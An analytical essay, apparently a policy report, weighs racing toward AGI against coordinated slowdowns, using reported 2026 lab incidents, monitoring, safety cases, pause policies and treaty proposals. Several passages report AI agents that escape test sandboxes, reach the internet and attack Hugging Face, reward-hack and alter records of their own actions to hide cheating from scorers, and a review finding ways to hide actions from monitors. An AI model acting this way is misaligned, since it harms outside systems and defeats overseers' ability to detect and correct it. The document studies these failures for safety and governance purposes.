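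The September incident was an early test of this approach. The run lasted about five times the 30-minute limit, partly because it didn't stop automatically, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to stop. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Within about a month, it moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and gave outside testers new rules. The testers must now check that the environment is sealed before each test, watch the run as it happens, and make sure the task can be solved, because models look for other routes when it can't. They should also tell a model that it should not use the internet, rather than that it has no access, since the model may discover that it does.

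These are simple measures, and Anthropic had been working hard on security since April. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had paused most new features. It also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, because new ones were arriving faster than staff could check them. More than 10 percent had problems, such as rewarding a model for cheating. But this work did not cover the outside tests, for which Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples after the tests were over.

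Anthropic postponed its next training run later in the year, which helped free staff to fix the more than 18,000 internal security issues mentioned earlier, according to The Straits Times.

Fixing security weaknesses may also become a bottleneck outside the laboratories. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos reveals security gap*, reported in April that AI was making weaknesses far easier to find than to fix. A company has to change its systems one at a time and check that each change doesn't break something else. One person Goldman interviewed expected defenders to be at a disadvantage for at least a year.

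Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the companies' changes but told Nolan that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing" (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Most of the summer's fixes did focus on detecting and stopping bad behaviour, though some, such as stronger isolation, were meant to prevent it.

### Models that are harder to monitor

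Much of today's monitoring relies on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. If an agent writes that it is looking for a way out of the sandbox, a program can detect this before the agent finds one. OpenAI expanded this kind of monitoring after July.

Monitoring has weaknesses that would matter more during takeoff. Forlini recounts that in the Hugging Face incident, agents altered records of their own actions so that the automatic scorer wouldn't detect their cheating. A monitor that relied on the same records would have missed the cheating too, so developers need records that agents can't change.

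Developers can also accidentally teach a model to hide some of its reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to conceal the rest. Anthropic tries hard to avoid rewarding reasoning this way, but found in the spring that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to do so.

OpenAI wrote on 30 November that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, and it has said that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. It wants monitorability, meaning how well people or tools can tell what a model is doing, to be the main condition for passing the first of several capability thresholds. This is a good condition, but it is awkward for a racer because a monitor that works well on the last model before takeoff may work badly on the first one after it, and the racer may not be able to tell.

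Developers are looking for signs that don't depend on what a model writes. OpenAI uses classifiers that examine the model's internal activity, along with automated investigators that follow up on suspicious cases. These tools also need testing, and someone has to deal with their mistakes. If a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor raises a false alarm on 1 percent of them, it has 1,000 false alarms to review each day. At half an hour each, that takes more than 60 people working full time. The company will want to automate the decision or make the monitor less sensitive, and either could let a real escape through. At Anthropic, some reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms.

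### Safety cases

Requiring a developer to argue in writing that its system is safe can reveal missing safeguards before an accident. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls this a safety case and defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries.

A safety case for a hacking test might claim that the model can't do serious harm because it can't reach the internet, and that if it got online, monitors would notice and stop it in time. Both claims need evidence. An outside expert could ask when someone last tested the network block, or who would stop the run overnight.

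For AI, the argument that a system is safe has to start before release, because a model can do damage while its developer is still training it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) therefore asks developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before frontier training.

OpenAI's September incident shows what safety cases can and can't do. The company's safety case for the training run rested on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. The second held, but detection didn't stop the run. The written case at least made it easy to see afterwards which assumption had failed.

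It is also easy to overestimate the protection from several layers of defence. If a network block fails in one run out of 100 and the monitor misses one escape in 100, a model escapes unnoticed in one run out of 10,000, provided that the two failures are independent. If the same mistake disables both layers, a model escapes unnoticed in 100 runs out of 10,000. OpenAI drew this lesson from the Hugging Face incident when it called for controls that are independent of one another.

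### Improving safeguards through use

Even a good safety case for AGI would rest on guesses about systems that nobody has built. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024), Karnofsky argues that companies should introduce imperfect safeguards anyway and improve them as they go.

Karnofsky compares AI with nuclear power, where regulators calculate the risk of one fairly specific kind of accident, damage to the reactor core. The risks of AI are broader and vaguer. To estimate how much a future model would help someone make a biological weapon, researchers would want to study such a model, but by the time it exists, it might already be dangerous. Risk management for AI could take decades to mature. Karnofsky doubts that the world will wait that long for AI, and he also thinks it would be a bad idea to go without safeguards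 until then.

Karnofsky proposes treating safety rules the way technology companies treat products, by publishing a first version, finding out what doesn't work and revising it. One of his examples is Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, which the company called exploratory. Critics will find such rules vague and poorly justified, but he thinks they should care more about how often a company revises the rules and whether it eventually answers its open questions.

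ASL-3 supports his view, since Anthropic released it expecting imperfections and kept improving it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports another success. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. It argued that this showed the value of deploying models step by step.

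OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The incidents of 2026 can still count in favour of Karnofsky's approach. The agents took some internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face, but they didn't attack a hospital or a power grid. Both companies discovered what had happened, published it and fixed many faults within weeks. Anthropic also has some evidence that its earlier work helped. It deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or could have rewarded it. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while none of the company's ordinary models behaved as badly. Outsiders haven't repeated the experiment, but it suggests that the repairs made in the spring may have prevented something worse.

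The less comfortable reading is that two of the best-resourced AI companies lacked basic measures when they needed them, even though most of those measures already existed. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, but it had turned them off to measure the models' full hacking ability. It could have let the models hack freely inside the test while monitoring them from outside. Anthropic could have checked whether the internet connection was open.

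In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz objects more generally that a developer who repairs one problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb". Each repair removes a failure people have seen, but perhaps leaves those that are harder to see. OpenAI's September incident gives him some support, because the agent misbehaved even though training already penalised the behaviour correctly.

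Learning from failures works if people notice each one, survive it and have time to make repairs before the next. In 2026, people survived the failures and noticed them, though sometimes late and partly because another company raised the alarm. Takeoff would leave less time for repairs. If a round of repairs takes a month, as Anthropic's did in August, a developer in the earlier example could complete six rounds before dangerous systems arrive if progress runs at four times the ordinary pace, but only two at ten times. At ten times the pace, models would advance by ten months' worth of ordinary progress between rounds, so each set of repairs would have to protect against a much more capable model than the one that revealed the faults.

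## Slowing down at the critical point

The last of the seven conditions is that a racer can still stop to finish alignment work and safeguards if they aren't ready when dangerous systems arrive. The other conditions are of little use without this one. The plan is to go fast while AI is fairly harmless, reach AGI with a lead, and use that lead to pause briefly before full deployment.

Stopping can mean that a developer stops training a more capable model, stops using its newest model for research, or keeps a finished model from customers. If it only delays the release, the model still runs inside the company, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began with internal use.

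### Why go fast first and stop later

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for this order by considering the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, so a world without superintelligence is dangerous for them too. He leaves out future generations and more exotic matters, such as whether we live in a simulation.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has 40 years left without it. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone as unlikely to die as a healthy 20-year-old is today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, life expectancy after launching is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below about 97 percent.

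The threshold is so high because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added just 20 years, people would gain from a launch only if the risk was below 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. People may also care less about their thousandth year than about the next one. Bostrom accepts that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and his later models allow for this.

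A more useful model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the continuous rate at which research lowers it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the result is negative, it's best to launch immediately. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50 percent.

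| Fall in risk per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

With each additional year of waiting, the average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the benefits arrive. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as a year of safety research lowers the risk from AGI by more than about two percentage points, or somewhat less if the risk is still very high. Waiting achieves too little if the research is very slow, and need not last long if it is very fast.

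Bostrom favors a late pause because he assumes a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a return to the earlier pace or slower. A year of delay therefore improves safety more after AGI exists than before. It can even be worth hurrying to AGI to reach this stage sooner. In one case where AGI would by default arrive in five years, in his model, the best time to launch is after 1.3 years, including any pause.

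Suppose, for illustration, that a new AGI would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if its developer deployed it immediately. Three months of work on it would cut the risk to 10 percent, another year would cut it to 6 percent, and each further year would remove only half a percentage point. People have about a 0.6 percent chance of dying during the first three months and a 2.5 percent chance during the next year. Both delays are worthwhile because they reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than that. A further year would not, so the best pause is 15 months.

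A leader who could stop for only three months would still get 10 of the 14 points, which helps racers, whose leads are short. But if having the AGI didn't speed up safety research, and the risk kept falling by 20 percent a year, three months would lower it only from 20 to about 19 percent. The case for a brief stop therefore depends on the windfall, which Bostrom assumes but nobody has measured. The experiments with automated alignment research suggest that it could be large for failures researchers know how to test for, and much smaller for the rest.

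His models also assume that the danger starts at launch, so a developer can safely study the finished system throughout the pause. He admits that there may be no single moment of launch. If a system can escape while researchers are testing it, some of the danger comes before the pause can help, and hurrying to AGI brings that danger sooner.

Counting future generations could greatly change the answer. Bostrom leaves that analysis for later, but he argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile from this perspective if they make extinction less likely. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first, since the people who die during the wait are few compared with everyone who might live later. If that chance were 0.1 percent a year, and research cut a 50 percent AI risk by 20 percent a year, the best wait would be about 21 years instead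 of seven, and the AI risk at launch would be below half a percent.

People alive today also have different interests. Someone who is old or seriously ill gains from an early launch, while a healthy young person can wait. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would on balance favour launching sooner.

He doesn't recommend any particular policy, because a badly timed or badly designed pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. A pause might also never end if those in charge always find a reason to wait a little longer.

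Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause on its own and use up some of its lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But in his models, the best pause often lasts months to a few years, and he acknowledges that today's leads are only a few months.

### Two plans for spending a lead

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer advises his imagined developer, Magma, to scale aggressively and prepare its safety work until AI makes AI software research perhaps three times as fast. That way, Magma doesn't use up its lead on models that pose little danger.

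Knowing when Magma has reached the threshold is difficult. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic would put Magma well below it, while applying Tadepalli's formula to the productivity that Anthropic's staff reported would put Magma above it. METR's figure is more reliable, but it covers the past year, so it might cross the threshold only after Magma has.

A late switch leaves Magma little time. If Magma and its nearest rival are both moving three times as fast as usual, a lead of three months at the usual pace lets Magma stop for only one calendar month. It can't build extreme security in a month, so Clymer wants it to prepare before the threshold.

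*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will there is to deal with the danger. More political will means more time for safety work. Greenblatt adds a Plan E for a world where hardly anyone tries to deal with the danger.

| Plan | Political will | Time and work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
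| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years of focused safety work |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend its lead | 2 to 9 months, then a quick and perhaps rough handover of research to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company cares, but the institution mostly doesn't | No lead set aside, and limited computing power for the team |
| E | Almost none | Hardly any safety work, so the priority is to create political will |

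Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. The risk is about 45 percent under Plan D, in which perhaps ten people inside each company try to put safety measures in place. The Plan D figure comes from *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, who regards Plan D as roughly today's world. The post also reports that Greenblatt now expects a smaller difference between Plans A and D.

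These are one researcher's judgements, and they don't separate the effect of time from the effect of effort, because a world that spends ten years on safety would also take it more seriously in other ways. So if the managers of a Plan D company used nine extra months to improve their products, the extra time might help much less than moving the company to Plan C.

A company might have plenty to do during a pause. The post quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who used to think that solving misalignment would take a brilliant new insight. He now thinks that something like 40 measures, none of which seem very hard, would probably remove much of the problem. But he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or desire to implement.

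Greenblatt recommends that people concentrate on improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. This seems sensible because a company can adopt Plan C without waiting for a government or a rival. The company does need a lead, though, and three months is near the bottom of his range. Greenblatt and a colleague have since written a longer roadmap for a responsible company in this situation, which they call a very rough draft, according to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*.

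### Who would stop, and on what signal

A company can make its promise to stop more credible by deciding in advance what would trigger a pause. Anthropic did this in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be and set out the safeguards each level required. Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more capable before its own safeguards were ready. The only exception was for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

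The second version, from October 2024, gave more weight to what competitors did. Anthropic kept the thresholds and the possibility of a pause, but said it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that its own models would add little to the danger in that case.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The original pledge had lasted less than two and a half years.

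One can reasonably argue for the change, because if two companies are level and only the careful one stops, the careless one takes the lead and the world may be no safer. But the leading companies are usually close together, so if all of them adopted Anthropic's new rule, none would have to stop when a race is most dangerous. A pledge to stop is also most useful when stopping is hard, since a company that could stop easily would hardly need one.

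Both leading companies have since made looser promises, with conditions that each company judges for itself. In his November essay, Amodei still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would recognise this situation and then stop. OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard if continuing would pose "an unacceptable safety risk".

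Passing safety tests can be weak evidence that a system is safe, as one of Bostrom's models shows. In the model, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails any given test 20 percent of the time, and a system with a 10 percent chance fails 10 percent of the time. The riskier system would pass three tests in a row about half the time. If a developer initially thought the two risk levels equally likely, three passes would make it only 59 percent confident that it had the safer system. Tests like these can expose a terrible system, but a developer can't rely on them to determine when a system of uncertain risk is safe enough.

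He adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision based on the results. A developer that has announced a launch date and knows a rival is three weeks behind may be neither.

### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down more than once in 2026, so there is now some evidence of what companies do without a law or an agreement.

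| Slowdown | Trigger | Scope | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Stronger isolation and monitoring; Astra launched on 3 September |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models with tools | 11 days | New weaknesses found and repaired; training resumed on 1 October |
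| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Public release | No end date announced in September | Planned October release shelved |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions by Claude models in hacking tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Automatic blocking of escape attempts; most outbound internet traffic cut off by default |
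| Anthropic, from November | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Staff moved to security and monitoring |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Concern about recursive self-improvement | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Announced on 30 November, so too recent to judge |

During pretraining, a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. It later practises tasks and receives rewards for success, a stage called reinforcement learning. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra in late September.

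The August pause applied to only some of OpenAI's work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided task by task what could resume. The company gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to more secure systems. A significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold on 18 August, after the two-week pause had ended.

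Some of the competitive disadvantage continues after the pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power to run more agents.

OpenAI said it ended its September pause on 1 October, resuming training and internal use of its frontier models, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown faults that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

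It is a good sign that OpenAI used the time to attack its own defences, but outsiders had to take its word that the repairs were good enough. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

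Anthropic's delay of its next model is different because no accident forced it. Amodei calls it a proactive step to meet a higher standard, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security haven't improved enough by January. The company has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. After the summer's pauses, the pseudonymous commentator Roon, whom Nolan quotes, asked companies to slow down before an incident next time, as Anthropic has now done.

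### What a pause costs

Six weeks is 46 percent of a three-month lead. If rivals move at twice the ordinary pace, they make three months of ordinary progress in six weeks, which would use up the whole lead. OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, a little over a quarter of three months.

These are upper limits, since none of the pauses stopped all of a company's work. Anthropic's researchers could keep developing methods and improving existing models while the pretraining run waited. The waiting period slows a company's work even less. If a company finished a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of research about 15 percent of the time, and researchers could still use the previous one. But with a 90-day wait, the top of Amodei's recommended range, researchers could almost never use the newest model to help build the next one.

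These slowdowns seem to have been more than publicity. Both companies were reportedly preparing for enormous stock market listings when they paused in the summer, and OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Employees may have helped bring the pauses about. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking for a way to slow frontier AI if necessary, and Nolan reports that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result. Anthropic had dropped its pledge by then, so a company may slow down even without a pledge in place.

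A stop at the edge of takeoff would be harder than the 2026 slowdowns. Most of those followed a visible failure, such as an agent reaching the internet, but a model that hides its aims may give no such warning. The slowdowns with a known length lasted days or weeks, whereas Plan C needs two to nine months. A company could also lose far more of its technological lead from a week's delay near takeoff than from a week's delay in 2026.

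The companies also chose for themselves when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again, without knowing what safety standards their competitors kept. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that others can verify, instead of case-by-case decisions.

Carlsmith thought that slowing down early might give companies useful practice, and OpenAI's experience gives this some support. OpenAI noticed the September escape much sooner than the Hugging Face attack, and its second pause covered more kinds of work. Bostrom warns that early pauses could use up people's willingness to pause again. This hasn't appeared so far, though the pauses have been short enough that few people had reason to lose patience.

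### When the reason for racing disappears

A racer may also have to stop because the race no longer makes sense, for example if its rival turns out not to be racing. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is one case in which the racer kept going anyway.

The project grew out of the fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found German documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany wasn't close to having one. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project nevertheless tested its first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

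Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He is the only scientist known to have left for this reason. He later recalled that some colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they worried about their careers. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, testified in 1954 that the staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender.

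The comparison has limits. The United States was still at war with Japan, so its government had another reason to want the bomb. The bomb project was also a single wartime programme under military command, and other large projects have ended when their purpose disappeared. But the case shows how a new reason can replace the old one when a project is close to success. By 1945 the United States had spent close to $2 billion on the bomb and employed well over 100,000 people to build it.

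An AI company that learned China wasn't trying to build superintelligence would still face pressure from investors, customers and American competitors to keep racing. A government would still want the military and economic benefits. Racers could guard against these pressures by saying now what evidence would lead them to stop, such as inspections showing that no rival has a comparable project.

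## Racing compared with a coordinated slowdown

The four proposals below, which range from a waiting period in American law to an international halt, are alternatives to both racing and letting a less careful rival win. If those were the only two options, racing might be the best plan available, even to someone who admits all its weaknesses.

| Proposal | Who has to agree | How outsiders would check | What the leaders give up |
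|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles for legislation | The US Congress | Mandatory tests, audits, and evaluators inside companies | Some speed, mainly in using new models for AI research |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | All leading developers | A shared measure of capability | The freedom to go past a threshold before their safeguards are ready |
| The AI Futures Project's Plan A | The United States and China | Tracing chips and inspecting data centres | America's lead, and superintelligence until about 2040 |
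| MIRI's draft agreement | The United States, China and then other countries | Tracing chips, inspecting clusters and policing research | More capable general AI for as long as it remains unsafe |

### A speed limit in American law

Amodei's proposal needs only one government. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek account of his November essay, he wants a law with five parts:

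1. Companies assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The authorities can block the training or use of models above certain capability levels if safeguards haven't improved to match.

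In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The wait hardly matters while each model takes months to build, but becomes more important as the loop speeds up. Even if AI could build its successor in a day, a company that waited 90 days each time could build only about four models a year, or six if it waited 60 days. But the wait doesn't limit how much each model improves on the last. Companies would also argue about what counts as a new model, since many small updates can add up to a large advance.

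The embedded evaluators are meant to check that companies comply. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Mowshowitz likes the idea of tests and audits but worries that they wouldn't constrain companies. He doesn't know how to specify a risk report that a company couldn't game.

Racers object that Chinese companies wouldn't have to wait. If each wait set an American company back one month, and it went through four models in a year, it would lose four months of its six- or seven-month lead. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and protect weights and algorithms from theft. He backs three bills on chip controls: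 the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act.

This answer depends on export controls that work better than the current ones, which Chinese developers have found ways around. It also makes a later agreement with China harder, because China has little reason to trust a country that is trying to cut off its supply of chips.

A law might also come too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei compares politicians to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, because they act so slowly. He therefore wants companies to set common standards while they wait for Congress, but he has said that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less.

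### Limits measured by perplexity

Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could make its models more capable until it reached a threshold, and would then have to show that its safeguards were good enough before continuing to the next one. The limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity is how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. Suppose a text has four words, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 before seeing them. These multiply to 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. That is the same uncertainty as choosing among 2.8 equally likely words each time. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is

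perplexity = [1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)]^(1/*N*).

Perplexity falls fairly smoothly as models improve, and developers can measure it without testing dangerous skills. But comparisons are fair only if all developers use the same text and no model has seen it in training. Perplexity also doesn't capture much of what a model learns later by practising tasks, or what a thousand copies can do together. A developer could avoid crossing a perplexity threshold by making its model better at long tasks instead of at predicting text.

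To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor its models. OpenAI doesn't name anyone who would judge this, measure the models or punish a company that ignored the limits. A rival could refuse to take part, or could leave its best unreleased model out of the measurements. OpenAI has published its own perplexity scores over time, although they are commercially sensitive, hoping others will do the same. These scores let others follow OpenAI's progress, but nobody can use them to check a secret model in another company or country.

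### A joint slowdown with China

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a scenario in which the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it pays. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, describes roughly these steps:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies can design or make them, so both governments can order these companies to sell only to licensed customers.
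2. They trace existing chips, mostly through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use, and move them to licensed sites that both countries can inspect.
3. They set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Companies go on training and selling models below the ceiling.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as good as the most brilliant humans, keep these under heavy guard, and use them for alignment research.
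5. They go further only once they are very sure that the systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040.

The AI Futures Project thinks China might agree to a coordinated slowdown, because it shares some of the same worries and is behind, so it would gain from an enforced tie. The United States would be harder to persuade, because it would have to give up its lead.

The plan assumes that each country hides as many chips as it can. The forecasters estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach a runaway takeoff with the rest. With 1.5 percent of the chips, the same amount of computing takes about 67 times as long, so work that would take all of a country's chips two months would take the hidden ones about 11 years. But a smaller training run, one that would use 5 percent of a country's chips for three months, would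 take the hidden chips only ten months. The plan might therefore prevent a secret takeoff but still leave a country able to train a frontier model in secret.

Plan A has an end date partly because agreements between rivals rarely last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret projects easier over time.

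### A halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants to halt AI development before it reaches superintelligence. In a draft agreement from November 2025, the MIRI researcher Aaron Scher and his colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, perhaps a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. The halt would have no fixed end date and would last until AI development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

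The limit of 16 chips follows from the limit on training, though it seems extremely strict. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would take about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations, so a cluster too small to monitor would be of little use to someone trying to cheat.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection by doing more with the same number of calculations, so the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would restrict what scientists may study, which goes well beyond inspecting machines.

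A country that cheated successfully could gain more under a halt than under Plan A, because the honest countries' AI would have stopped improving. Under Plan A, the honest countries would have AIs as good as brilliant human researchers to help them detect and respond to a secret project. Supporters of a halt can reply that those AIs may themselves be the danger. Countries could also refuse to join, but advanced chips are made by companies in a few countries, so a coalition that included those countries could deny chips to outsiders. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

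### What inspectors could verify

Chips are the easiest thing to verify, because they are physical objects that few factories can make. Large data centres are also hard to hide, since some use as much power as a city.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one answering customers' questions. Astral Codex Ten says equipment that could show the difference, without revealing everything else, would take one to two years to get ready. A government that starts building it only when takeoff begins would probably get it too late. Supporters of racing may be right that nobody could verify a slowdown today, but that is partly because nobody has finished the equipment.

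No inspector can reliably verify that people aren't inventing better algorithms. A few researchers can come up with an idea without any chips and test it on a small number of them. If software became twice as efficient every year, then in about six years the hidden 1.5 percent of a country's chips could do as much as all of its chips can do today. Inspectors could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and embedded evaluators could read internal plans. These measures would make a secret programme riskier to run, but they couldn't prove that none existed.

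Rules that exempt safety research have a similar weakness, because one experiment can serve both safety and capabilities. The blog Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's waiting period, since the company itself decides which work counts as safety. It also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training run or will see when the run starts.

Imperfect verification can still deter cheating. In one version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone is worth 4, and a mutual race is worth 1. Suppose inspectors catch cheating with probability *d*, and the other side then starts racing too. Cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d* = 4 − 3*d*, which is less than 3 if *d* is above one third. Inspectors could therefore miss more than half of all cheating and still deter it. But they would have to catch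 it before the cheating side had won, and during takeoff they might have only weeks. A government might also insist on better odds, because being the only one to hold back is the worst outcome in the game.

### Power, incumbents and delayed benefits

A slowdown needs somebody with the power to stop others, and critics worry about who that would be. In a passage that Freedom Bunker reposted, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

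The worry applies even more to Plan A. Two governments would decide how capable AI may become, while other countries would have less than a real vote. Once everyone was very certain that the AIs were aligned, AIs would take control of nuclear weapons, while people would still decide ordinary policy. If people were wrong, they might be unable to take that control back.

Supporters of Plan A can reply that racing also concentrates power, perhaps in one company or government with no inspectors. Under Plan A, at least two rivals watch each other, and everyone in the world can use the resulting AI. This is a good reply to racers who expect a decisive advantage, but it is weaker against people who expect several companies to stay close together, because competition between those companies already limits what any one of them can do.

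Le Pogam also argues that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will keep new competitors out. Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier developers, so most start-ups could ignore them, but a start-up that wanted to become a frontier developer could not.

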